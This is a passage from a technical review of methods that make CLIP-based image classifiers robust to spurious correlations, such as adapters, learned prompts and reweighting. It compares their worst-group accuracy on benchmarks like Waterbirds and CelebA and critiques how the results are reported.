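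| JTT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| Contrastive adapters | 83.7% | 90.0% | 77.9% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Recalibration | 76.9% | 73.7% | 81.5% | 88.2% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |

PPA has the highest WGA in every column except Waterbirds with the ViT-L/14. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that, with the ResNet-50, it beats recalibration by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA. Contrastive adapters are a stronger baseline in both cases, and PPA beats them by only 0.6 and 1.1 points.

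You et al. report 69.9% for contrastive adapters on the ResNet's Waterbirds embeddings, compared with 83.7% in the other paper. Recalibration scores 7 points above the lower figure and almost 7 below the higher one. The 13.8-point gap between two runs of the same baseline is larger than most of the gains in this literature.

PPA's advantage on MetaShift is smaller than it looks, because the zero-shot model already does well. JTT, contrastive adapters and recalibration all score below the zero-shot ResNet. The test set has only 65 images of outdoor cats, so one prediction can change worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points.

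The evidence from BAR, the dataset of actions in typical places, is weaker still. With the ResNet-50, PPA reached 76.8%, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot classification and 58.5% for JTT. All the reported values are consistent with fractions of the 82 test images of throwing, which would mean PPA classified two more of them correctly than the zero-shot model. With the ViT-L/14, its lead over JTT would be one image. One merit of the BAR results is that Zhu and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint, because no validation set was available.

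Average accuracy usually falls when WGA rises. On Waterbirds, PPA's average accuracy was 88.3% with the ResNet-50 and 94.6% with the ViT-L/14, compared with 93.5% and 97.6% for the linear probes. PPA produced similar WGA gains with other encoders, raising the Waterbirds WGA of a linear probe from 56.8% to 83.5% on a ViT-B/32 and from 66.5% to 84.4% on a ViT-B/16.

### When errors are a poor guide

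A mislabelled image also counts as an error, even when the model classifies it correctly. Suppose someone flips 5% of the Waterbirds labels at random. That is 240 images, the same as the number of exceptions, and about 228 of them would be typical images. A model that follows the background would predict "waterbird" for a waterbird on water labelled "landbird", so the image would enter the error set, just as a real landbird on water would. The error set would also include the 228 or so exceptions whose labels are still correct, so about half of it would be mislabelled images. Giving those mislabelled images more weight trains the second model to misclassify birds.

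For this reason, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) do not use errors as a signal in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They build a reference set in which minority groups make up a large share, then compare training images with reference images of the same class. Optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, gives each training image a value $f_i$ that is low if the image fits the reference set. The image's training weight is proportional to $w_i^0\,e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $w_i^0$ is its base weight.

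A waterbird mislabelled as a landbird should resemble few of the landbirds in the reference set and so should get a low weight. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under label noise, including noise concentrated in the minority groups. But building the reference set requires images with group labels.

The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a few group labels to reweight its training data. When up to 40% of the class labels in the reweighted data were randomly flipped, its accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority images got weights close to zero. If a practitioner can get a few group labels, they seem to protect better against wrong class labels than inferring groups from a model's errors does.

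A strong encoder causes a different problem, because it may make too few errors to infer the groups from. The earlier calculation for a model that combines bird and background optimally shows how quickly the number of errors falls as the encoder improves. The table applies that calculation to 4,795 images with two equally common classes and 240 exceptions.

| Accuracy from the bird alone | Exceptions flagged | Typical images flagged | Exceptions among flagged images |
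|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 22 | 90% |
| 90% | 107 | 34 | 76% |
| 99% | 11 | 7 | 61% |

In the bottom row, the first model finds fewer than 5% of the exceptions, but this does little harm on this dataset because such a model is already 95.5% accurate on them. The middle row is more worrying because the model misses more than half of the exceptions and is only 55.3% accurate on them. PPA's projection addresses this problem by making the first model worse at recognising birds.

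Errors may also be unrelated to a spurious feature. On Living-17, where the groups are kinds of animal within a class, JTT had lower WGA than a linear probe, at 44.0% versus 53.3% with the ResNet-50 and 78.7% versus 84.0% with the ViT-L/14. PPA did better than both, at 65.0% and 85.0%.

Splitting each class into correctly and incorrectly classified images gives only two pseudo-groups, which is too few to separate the groups created by several spurious features. UrbanCars has four groups per class, and an image where only the background is misleading may be placed with the typical images or with those where both cues are misleading. Garg and colleagues saw this merging on a version of MNIST with five classes of digits and five colours, where each class has one usual colour and four rare ones. They found that 83.7% of the digits in rare colours ended up in a single pseudo-group for their class,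 so balancing the pseudo-groups wouldn't balance the colours within them.

### Newer evidence on inferred groups

Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, also starts from errors but needs no group labels for validation. After a first round of training, it splits each class into an easy branch for correctly classified images and a hard branch for the others, then trains a separate classifier for each branch. At test time, the branch with the highest score determines the class. The lowest validation accuracy on any branch replaces WGA as the criterion for choosing settings.

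With a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, Garg and colleagues report a WGA of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.5% and 40.6% for JTT when Liu and colleagues tuned it without group labels. The same comparison lists a higher WGA on Waterbirds, 92.5%, for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps and also uses no group labels. Neither method's results come from CLIP, so how well they would work on its embeddings remains open.

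The hard branches contained 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 82.2% of landbirds on water, while the easy branches contained 89.5% of waterbirds on water and 92.3% of landbirds on land. But the groups differ greatly in size. At these rates, the hard landbird branch for the training set would contain 151 landbirds on water and possibly as many as 269 landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that typical images can outnumber minority images in a hard branch when the imbalance is severe.

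*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested groups inferred by another technique, SpRAy, which clusters a model's heatmaps. WGA was generally lower with these groups than with true labels, and on some datasets the inferred labels were too poor to use. In some cases, however, the inferred labels gave better results, such as with group DRO on a CelebA task about smiling. The study favours a rival method that needs no group labels, but as in PPA's ablation, true labels usually helped, by an amount that varied with the dataset.

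## Adapters and learned prompts

The methods in this section keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train a small module around them. They rely on the claim that the frozen embedding already contains the information a classifier needs to recognise the classes in every group, so the module only has to extract it. Zhang and Ré infer this from the success of their adapters. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the image embeddings don't need to change at all. However, a module that receives only the embedding can't recover information the encoder has discarded.

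### Groups that lie far apart

Zero-shot CLIP labels an image with embedding $u$ a waterbird if $u\cdot d>0$, where $d=w_{\text{water}}-w_{\text{land}}$ is the difference between the two class embeddings. For two images of the same class,

$$|u_1\cdot d-u_2\cdot d|\le\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$$

Images that lie close together therefore get similar scores. If images of ducks in woods lie far from images of ducks on ponds, the class boundary can separate the two groups.

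CLIP embeddings can place images from some groups closer to images of the wrong class than to images of their own. Zhang and Ré gave each test image the class of the most similar training image, using CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 39.9% on Waterbirds and 19.4% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA was 91.1%, so the worst group must be the blond men. For about four in five of them, the most similar training image shows someone whose hair isn't blond. This is partly because the training set contains few blond men.

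Under this inequality, two groups can still get the same scores when they are far apart in a direction perpendicular to $d$, so bringing them together is only one way to treat them alike.

Cross-entropy doesn't pull the groups together because, with two classes, the loss on a waterbird is $\log(1+e^{-u\cdot d/\tau})$, which depends on the embedding only through the score $u\cdot d$. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a score of 0.046 already gives the correct class a probability of 99%, and the gradient almost vanishes. A plain adapter can therefore fit the 56 waterbirds on land by moving each one just across the boundary, leaving them among the landbirds. New photographs of waterbirds on land may well fall on the wrong side.

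### Contrastive adapting

In contrastive adapting, Zhang and Ré train the two-layer adapter described at the start, adding a loss that compares images with each other. The method has four steps.

1. Predict the class of every training image without any training. Each image with a wrong prediction becomes an anchor.
2. For each anchor $a$, draw a set $P$ of positives, which are correctly predicted images of the anchor's class, and a set $M$ of negatives. The negatives come from the images of other classes that lie closest to the anchor, which makes them hard to tell apart from it.
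3. Update the adapter with the contrastive loss below.
4. Update it again with cross-entropy, on a training set that repeats the wrongly predicted images of each class until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones.

The contrastive loss has the same form as the calibration loss in the previous section, but without the class centre. It uses the adapted embeddings to compare the anchor's similarity to each positive with its similarity to all the negatives.

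This loss is much harder to satisfy than cross-entropy, and the anchor has to move deep into its own class to satisfy it. Zhang and Ré set the temperature to 0.1 and drew 2,048 negatives on most datasets. If all the negatives are equally similar to the anchor, a positive outweighs them combined by 99 to 1 only when its similarity to the anchor is 1.22 higher than theirs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

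In the published set-up, the negatives on Waterbirds come from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class. Neither class has that many training images, so every image of the other class qualifies and the negatives aren't especially hard. This fits the recalibration finding in the previous section that random negatives do about as well as near ones.

For the first step on Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré split the image embeddings into two clusters and used these as the initial predictions instead of predictions from CLIP's text embeddings, because this gave a higher WGA on the validation set. Jiang and colleagues found that a similar clustering, for the ResNet-50 on CelebA, identified a person's sex with at least 95.5% accuracy in every group. If Zhang and Ré's clusters behaved the same way, their adapter was trained with something close to true group labels on that dataset.

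### What contrastive adapting gained

The next table gives the WGA of Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapters and two simpler modules. The balanced probe is deep feature reweighting (DFR), a linear classifier trained on equalised groups. It used the same initial predictions to infer the groups, and the table shows the better of its two versions. CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of small photographs of the same ten classes, and each collection is a group.

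| Encoder and module | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50, balanced probe | 63.9% | 89.6% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| ViT-L/14, plain adapter | 78.4% | 36.7% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| ViT-L/14, balanced probe | 65.9% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
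| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

On CelebA, the balanced probe nearly matches the contrastive adapter. With the ResNet-50, the 0.4-point gap is smaller than the effect of misclassifying one of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the probe's average accuracy is about a point higher. The improvement there seems to come from the inferred groups.

Waterbirds is better evidence for the contrastive loss, since training with it beats the balanced probe by about 20 points with either encoder. Zhang and Ré also tested each loss separately on the ResNet-50. WGA was 83.7% with both losses, 60.7% with the contrastive loss alone, and 56.3% with the resampled cross-entropy alone, which is slightly worse than the plain adapter. The contrastive loss alone also varied by 8.3 points between runs, because without the cross-entropy nothing keeps the images near their class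 embeddings. Across five CLIP encoders, adding the contrastive loss raised WGA by 17.9 points on average.

The gain over zero-shot classification is less clear. Zhang and Ré report 36.6% for the zero-shot ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in their main results but 49.8% in their appendix, so the gain is either 47.1 or 33.9 points. In their introduction, they also attribute the most striking zero-shot failure, a WGA of 6.0%, to CelebA, but their tables show that this figure is for Living-17 and that the figure for CelebA is 74.0%.

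The plain adapter beat the contrastive one on all five of the other image datasets that Zhang and Ré tested with the ResNet-50, including Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. They explain that ordinary training works better when the groups are balanced. That fits Living-17 but not CIFAR-10.02, where one collection supplies up to 4,039 training images per class and the other as few as 431. In all five datasets, though, knowing the group seems to help little in predicting the class, so there is no spurious correlation to remove. Pulling gibbons towards gorillas then does harm without any benefit. The figures for Living-17 are consistent with only 50 test images in the worst group, so the 8.7-point deficit there would be about four images.

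Contrastive adapters also need little data. When Zhang and Ré cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 images, with only one in the smallest group, WGA was 20.8 points above zero-shot, while a method that retrains an entire ResNet-50 fell below zero-shot. The adapter for ViT-L/14 has 197,632 parameters, three quarters as many as the one for ResNet-50. The published figures of 0.77% and 1.03% give the two adapters' sizes relative to an ordinary ResNet-50, so the ViT-L/14 adapter is far less than 0.77% of its own model.

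### Learning the text instead

Prompt tuning changes the class embeddings but not the image embeddings. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced the standard method, CoOp (Context Optimization). The paper warned that training on one dataset risks learning spurious correlations, but prompts trained on ImageNet made CLIP more accurate on four altered versions of ImageNet.

The robustness of learned prompts to a new dataset doesn't extend to groups within a dataset. Jiang and colleagues trained CoOp on CelebA with twelve learned vectors and measured a worst-group accuracy of 23.9% for the ViT-L/14 and 32.2% for the ResNet-50. Training only a few thousand parameters doesn't prevent this failure, because a single direction in a class embedding is enough to make predictions depend on a person's sex.

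Their remedy, debiased prompt tuning, adds two steps to CoOp. First, CLIP labels the spurious attribute. If the suspected attribute is the background, a person writes a text for each of its values, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and CLIP assigns each training image the value whose text matches it best. Combining these values with the class labels gives pseudo-groups for both training and validation.

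The second step reweights the loss. If $N_g$ is the size of a pseudo-group and $\bar p_g$ the average probability that the model gives to the correct class in it, each image starts with the weight

$$\hat w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\,e^{\eta(1-\bar p_g)}$$

The method then rescales the weights so that every class has the same total. It recomputes them for each batch and averages them with earlier values to avoid sudden changes. With $\eta=0$ this is ordinary group balancing. Larger values of $\eta$ give more weight to groups that the model still gets wrong.

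For example, suppose $\eta$ is 5 and the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.9 on waterbirds over water but 0.5 on waterbirds over land. The 56 waterbirds on land then carry 88% of their class's weight, and each counts about 140 times as much as a waterbird on water, compared with 19 times under balancing alone. Unlike in group DRO, a group's weight can't keep growing, because within a class it is at most $e^{\eta}$ times its balanced weight. Values of $\eta$ between 5 and 10 worked well on the three datasets.

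WGA was 86.5% on Waterbirds, 88.4% on CelebA and 93.8% on MetaShift with the ViT-L/14, and 81.2%, 90.0% and 87.7% with the ResNet-50. Replacing CLIP's attribute labels with true ones changed the ViT's results by at most 1.5 points and lowered two of the three, so the automatic labels are good enough here. Pseudo-groups from clustering gave only 47.8% on Waterbirds.

These results suggest that a classifier can become robust without bringing the groups' embeddings closer together. Debiased prompt tuning comes within half a point of the contrastive adapter on Waterbirds with the ViT, and it leaves the image embeddings unchanged. It also trains much faster. Jiang and colleagues report 4.7 minutes on Waterbirds and 9.3 on CelebA, compared with 30 and 270 for the contrastive adapter.

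The method also raised the WGA of two other vision-language models. On Waterbirds, BLIP's WGA rose from 45.5% with ordinary CoOp to 83.1%, and ALIGN's from 26.3% to 76.7%.

The size of the gains is uncertain because zero-shot baselines differ between papers. Jiang and colleagues measured a zero-shot WGA of 82.9% for the ViT-L/14 on CelebA, so training added only 5.5 points. For the same model, Zhang and Ré had found 62.1% and Zhu and colleagues 27.0%. Jiang and colleagues also emphasise the small gap between WGA and average accuracy. With the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds the gap was 2.2 points, but average accuracy was only 83.3%, well below the contrastive adapter's 89.4%.

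Debiased prompt tuning needs no group labels, but someone has to name the spurious attribute and CLIP has to be able to recognise it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both conditions and suggest that the method suits fairness problems, because sex, age and skin colour are known in advance. It would not help with an attribute nobody had thought of, such as a clothing clip on an X-ray.

### One prompt per group

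Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025), in *GroupCoOp*, also start from scattered groups, but they give each group a text of its own. For group $i$, which belongs to class $c$, the text encoder receives

$$t_i=[V_i^1,\,V_i^2,\,V_i^3,\,V_i^4,\,\text{name of class }c]$$

where the four vectors $V$ are learned separately for each group. Waterbirds thus has two texts ending in "waterbird" and two ending in "landbird". Training uses batches with equal numbers from each group and the cross-entropy of predicting the group. At test time the image gets the class of whichever group text is most similar to it.

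With one text per class, the boundary between classes in the embedding space must be flat. With two texts per class, the region for "waterbird" can have two separate parts, one for ducks on ponds and one for ducks in woods, so there is no need to move the embeddings of individual images or whole groups. Project-Probe-Aggregate, from the previous section, also learns a predictor for each group but then sums them, which makes the boundary flat again.

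Kim and colleagues expect the text encoder's knowledge to help most with very small groups, because the encoder already represents the class name and the learned vectors only have to adapt it. They argue that methods that transform the image embeddings have too few minority images to learn from, and often do worse than ordinary training. Zhang and Ré's results support this on the five datasets where the plain adapter won, but not on Waterbirds or CelebA.

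GroupCoOp needs no group labels for the training set because it uses those in the validation set to generate pseudo-labels. It trains a linear classifier on one part of the validation images to predict the attribute from the embedding, and uses the other part to set a confidence threshold. Training images whose predictions exceed the threshold get the predicted attribute, and the rest get one at random.

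Random labels can dilute a small group. If 3% of the images in Waterbirds fell below the threshold and were labeled at random, about 16 waterbirds on water would be added to the group "waterbird on land", which has about 55 real members. Few images fall below the threshold when the attribute is easy to recognize.

In Waterbirds, 599 of the 1,199 validation images are exceptions to the correlation, because backgrounds are evenly split within each class. The training set has only 240 exceptions. A practitioner with group labels for the validation set could also fit a classifier directly to its exceptions, as DFR does, so GroupCoOp has to beat this simple baseline.

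Kim and colleagues report that their method had the best WGA of those they compared, on five datasets and with five CLIP encoders, and that it sometimes did better than methods that retrain the whole network. They report that it trains 0.016% of the network's parameters. With four groups and text vectors of width 512, this amounts to 16 vectors, or 8,192 numbers.

### Two branches and a diffusion model

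Zhao and colleagues' dual-branch method, published in June 2026, is designed to find the spurious attribute without labels or names. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to rebuild images from noise, together with an encoder that represents each image as a set of concept tokens. Because the diffusion model has to rebuild the image from these tokens, each token tends to specialise in a single visible property.

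A linear classifier then learns the task from the tokens. The method keeps the images of each class that this classifier is most sure of, averages their tokens and scores concept $k$ for class $c$ by

$$r_{c,k}=\big|\langle\bar E_{c,k},\,\Delta W_k\rangle\big|$$

where $\bar E_{c,k}$ is the average token and $\Delta W_k$ the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes. Concepts that score highly for both classes count as spurious, and a threshold on them gives every image a pseudo-attribute. This carries the same assumption as inferring groups from errors, namely that the easiest cue is the wrong one. If the bird were easier to learn than the background, the method would treat the bird as spurious.

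On CelebA, it did find a person's sex. Swapping the selected concept between two images changed the sex of the generated face and left the pose and most other details unchanged. But the pseudo-attribute was right for only 50.3% of the blond men in the training set, the group that matters most. CLIP's zero-shot labels were right for at least 95.8% of every group in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so naming the attribute is simpler and more accurate when a name is available.

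The second stage trains two sets of prompt vectors inside a frozen ViT-B/16 image encoder. One branch predicts the class and the other predicts the pseudo-attribute. Each branch applies the kind of projection that Project-Probe-Aggregate uses on class names. The class branch removes from its features whatever the attribute classifier currently uses, and the attribute branch removes the class directions so that its features don't encode information about the bird. Both branches train with group DRO. The full version adds a second set of groups inferred by XRM, an earlier method.

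| Version | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | MetaShift WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt training | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Diffusion groups | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| XRM groups | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% |
| Diffusion groups, two branches | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
| Both kinds of groups | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Both kinds of groups, two branches | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

Groups from the existing method alone gave most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA. The two branches helped on every dataset with both kinds of groups, but lowered WGA on Waterbirds and MetaShift with the diffusion groups alone. WGA also depended on the number of prompt vectors per layer. On Waterbirds, it was 90.8% with ten vectors and between 84.5% and 87.9% with the other numbers Zhao and colleagues tried.

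Zhao and colleagues report the highest WGA among methods that train without group labels. The leads are only 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, and the comparison mixes encoders. For both contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate, it combines the ViT-L/14's result on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50's on CelebA. Zhao and colleagues don't state how their ViT-B/16 was pre-trained. With ordinary training, it reaches 67.4% on CelebA, far above the 24% to 37% of CLIP encoders with plain prompts or adapters, so the starting points differ.

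*Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) is a fairer comparison, because Zhao and colleagues follow its choice of encoder and prompts. It uses true group labels to balance training across groups, and they list its WGA as 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. The dual-branch method comes close to it on CelebA. The dual-branch method trains about 94,000 parameters, but that count excludes the diffusion model, which makes the whole procedure considerably more computationally demanding.

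### Low-rank updates

Low-rank updates could in principle do more than adapters and prompts, because they change the encoder and might restore information that the final embedding lacks. Most tests of them on CLIP report average accuracy, so there is little evidence about their effect on group robustness. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) applies the low-rank idea to the classifier instead of the encoder. Its method, MARLA, limits the correction to a few directions, which it selects using the probabilities the original model gave to the true labels.

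Limiting a correction to a low rank is unlikely, on its own, to remove a spurious correlation. A low rank makes it harder to memorise hundreds of separate images, because each needs its own details, but a model needs only one direction to follow the background. Any correction to a two-class classifier already has a rank of at most two, so the benefit has to come from which directions the method allows.

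### Images unlike the pre-training data

All the successes so far involve birds, faces, pets and other common web subjects. Zhang and Ré also tested satellite photographs from FMoW, where the task is to distinguish 62 kinds of building and land use and the groups are regions of the world. These are the results for the ResNet-50.

| Module | WGA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.5% | 13.2% |
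| Linear probe | 21.6% | 24.1% |
| Plain adapter | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| Contrastive adapter | 39.2% | 41.9% |

No module reaches 50% accuracy, either on average or in the worst region. Zhang and Ré say that when the images differ greatly from the pre-training data, embeddings may be insufficient and the encoder may need fine-tuning. The gap between average accuracy and WGA is below 3 points throughout because the model does badly everywhere, so the gap is not a useful measure here.

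These low scores could mean that the embeddings lack the information or that the module failed to extract it. The second is possible because the plain adapter nearly doubled the accuracy of the linear probe on the same embeddings. Comparing the module with an encoder fine-tuned on the same images would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and Ré didn't do that. The chest X-rays from the previous section suggest the same conclusion as the satellite images, since the recalibrated ResNet reached a WGA of only 54.4% on them.

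### The methods side by side

The methods differ in the labels they need as much as in what they train. The counts below are for Waterbirds and, for methods that use CLIP, the ResNet-50 model.

| Method | Group labels needed | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | Validation set | 263,424 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | None, but the attribute must have a name | 3,072 |
| GroupCoOp | Validation set, also used to label the training set | 8,192 |
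| Dual-branch method | Validation set, to choose the checkpoint | About 94,000, plus a diffusion model |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Validation set | 4,096 |

The next table compares WGA on identical CLIP encoders. The dual-branch method doesn't appear because its encoder isn't comparable. The prompt rows come from Jiang and colleagues and include a version of group DRO that trains the same prompt vectors with true group labels.

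| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned prompts | 49.1% | 32.2% | 58.4% | 23.9% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| Debiased prompt tuning | 81.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO on prompts | 83.7% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 88.9% |

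Every method that accounts for groups performs far better than ordinary prompt training, and the differences between these methods are mostly small. On the ViT's Waterbirds embeddings, all four score within a point of each other, whether they adjust the image embeddings, the class text embeddings or the weights of a linear classifier. This is what one would expect if the frozen embedding limits performance.

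The ranking of the four methods means little. Zhu and colleagues measured 75.1% and 90.8% for group DRO on the same two sets of Waterbirds embeddings, 8.6 points below and 3.4 points above the figures for prompts. If the attribute can be named, debiased prompt tuning needs the fewest labels and the least training time of these methods. Otherwise, a classifier trained on balanced inferred groups is the natural method to try first, and the contrastive loss is worth adding if that classifier fails as it did on Waterbirds.

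## Describing the spurious feature in words

Debiased prompt tuning uses the description of the spurious attribute only to sort training images into groups. Because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, a developer can also include the description in the training loss or remove its direction from the embeddings after training. Neither use requires training images labeled with the spurious attribute, such as the background, but a person or a language model still has to identify that attribute.

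### Separating classes and backgrounds during fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues add up to four losses to CLIP's contrastive loss when they fine-tune the projection layers. All four have the same form. For an example with embedding $z_i$, let $G$ be the examples in the batch that belong with it and $H$ those that don't. The loss is the average, over all $i$ and all $p$ in $G$, of

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in G}e^{z_i\cdot z_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in H}e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}}$$

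The losses differ in whether they compare images or texts, and in what counts as belonging together.

| Loss | Pulls together | Pushes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Class image loss | Images of the same class | Images of different classes |
| Class language loss | Different sentences with the same class name | Sentences with different class names |
| Spurious image loss | Images of the same group, such as waterbirds on water | Images of different groups |
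| Spurious language loss | Texts describing the same group | Texts describing different groups |

The spurious image loss needs a background label for every training image, while the spurious language loss needs only the descriptions. Yang and colleagues recommend combining either one with the two class losses.

It isn't obvious why the spurious losses should help. The class image loss pulls a duck in a wood towards a duck on a pond, and the spurious image loss pushes them apart again. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapters instead bring such groups together. Yang and colleagues also define the spurious losses in two ways. Their example separates all four groups, as in the table, but their formal definition uses only the attribute. Taken literally, that definition would pull ducks in woods towards landbirds in woods.

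The next table gives average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds.

| Training | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 WGA | ViT-L/14 average | ViT-L/14 WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Plain contrastive loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| With spurious language loss | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
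| With spurious image loss | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

Plain contrastive fine-tuning, which uses no description of the background, achieves almost all of the improvement over ordinary training that Yang and colleagues emphasise. That improvement is 23 points for the ResNet and 32 for the ViT. The new losses add 0.4 points on the ResNet, or about nine of the 2,255 test images of landbirds on water, and the language version adds nothing on the ViT.

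Average accuracy stays the same as with ordinary training for the ViT, as claimed, but falls by about 9 points for the ResNet. Compared with plain contrastive fine-tuning, the language version raises the ResNet's average accuracy by 3.4 points at the same WGA. All four new losses together reach 86.9% average accuracy and 78.2% WGA, the best reported combination for the ResNet. The better argument for these losses may therefore be that they recover some of the average accuracy that contrastive fine-tuning loses.

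It is unclear how much describing the background in words contributes to the improvement, because Yang and colleagues did not test the two class losses alone. All six combinations of losses they tried included a spurious loss. Three of the combinations left out one of the class losses, and all three had a lower WGA (72.0%, 75.1% and 76.1%) than plain contrastive fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues' method also failed on a harder pair of ImageNet classes, can openers and letter openers, where the spurious feature is the can. Average accuracy fell from 86.4% before fine-tuning to between 73.9% and 80.1% after every kind of fine-tuning, including theirs. They suggest that can openers vary too much in shape for the number of training images, and that their metal parts look like parts of a can. Describing a spurious feature in words can't separate it from the object if the image encoder represents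 both alike. They also warn that CLIP may not connect a rare or specialised term with its appearance, in which case labelled images are a safer choice.

### Keeping the response to backgrounds in place

In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use descriptions to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model new spurious features. They ask a language model for possible spurious correlations in natural images and get general concepts such as background, texture and resolution. They then ask for specific phrases for each concept. The main experiments use only backgrounds, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach".

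StarFT fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary class captions. It also writes a second caption for each image by adding a random background phrase to the class name, whether or not the phrase fits the picture. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $s_j$ that of the second caption of image $j$, the model's response is a probability for each caption that names a different class from the image's own:

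$$q_i(j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_i}e^{x_i\cdot s_k/\tau}}$$

The original zero-shot model gives its own probabilities $\tilde q_i$ for the same captions. The added loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Star}}=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j\tilde q_i(j)\log\frac{\tilde q_i(j)}{q_i(j)}$$

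For example, suppose a batch contains a photograph of a husky in snow and two captions for other classes, "a wolf in the snow" and "a fox on the beach". If the zero-shot model assigns these captions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and fine-tuning shifts them to 0.95 and 0.05 because the model has learned to rely on snow, the penalty is 0.14. The penalty excludes captions for the correct class so that a weak zero-shot model doesn't hold back the fine-tuned model as it learns that class. The penalty's weight starts at 0.5 and falls steadily during training.

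Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet and then tested them zero-shot on Waterbirds. StarFT raised WGA from the original model's 25.9% to 40.2%, and average accuracy from 87.1% to 90.1%. CaRot, the best of the four other fine-tuning methods, had a WGA of 27.1% and an average accuracy of 89.5%. StarFT therefore led CaRot by 13.1 points in WGA but only 0.6 in average accuracy.

A WGA of 40.2% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, and about half of what methods trained on Waterbirds achieve. The improvement over the zero-shot model is also larger than expected, because holding the response to backgrounds near its original value should prevent new reliance on them, but there is no reason it should reduce the reliance the model inherited. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may have helped the model recognise birds, or moved the boundary between the two classes.

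In an ablation on four altered versions of ImageNet, the choice of words seemed to matter little. Average accuracy was 60.6% without the penalty, 63.2% with the penalty on ordinary class captions, 63.8% with random text added to them and 64.2% with the background phrases. Most of the benefit came from staying close to the zero-shot model. The background phrases could matter more on Waterbirds, where the background is the main difficulty.

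### Mentioning the background in the prompt

Mentioning the spurious feature in the zero-shot prompt takes even less work. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on CLIP ViT-L/14 and concluded that it doesn't help. They reported these worst-group accuracies.

| What the prompt asks for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The class | 59.4% | 77.7% |
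| The class, ignoring the spurious attribute | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| The class and the spurious attribute together | 57.4% | 78.5% |
| Only the spurious attribute | 90.6% | 95.0% |

The Waterbirds results support their conclusion. On CelebA, however, the instruction to ignore the attribute raised WGA by 9 points and average accuracy by about as much. Setlur and colleagues describe the CelebA task as predicting sex, with hair colour as the spurious attribute. This reverses the usual set-up, so these figures aren't comparable with other CelebA results.

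CLIP's text encoder has no mechanism for following instructions. A zero-shot decision between two classes depends only on the difference between their text embeddings. If adding "ignore the background" to both prompts shifted both embeddings by the same vector, the shift would cancel out and the decision would not change. Any effect has to come from how the encoder combines the phrase with each class name, which is hard to predict.

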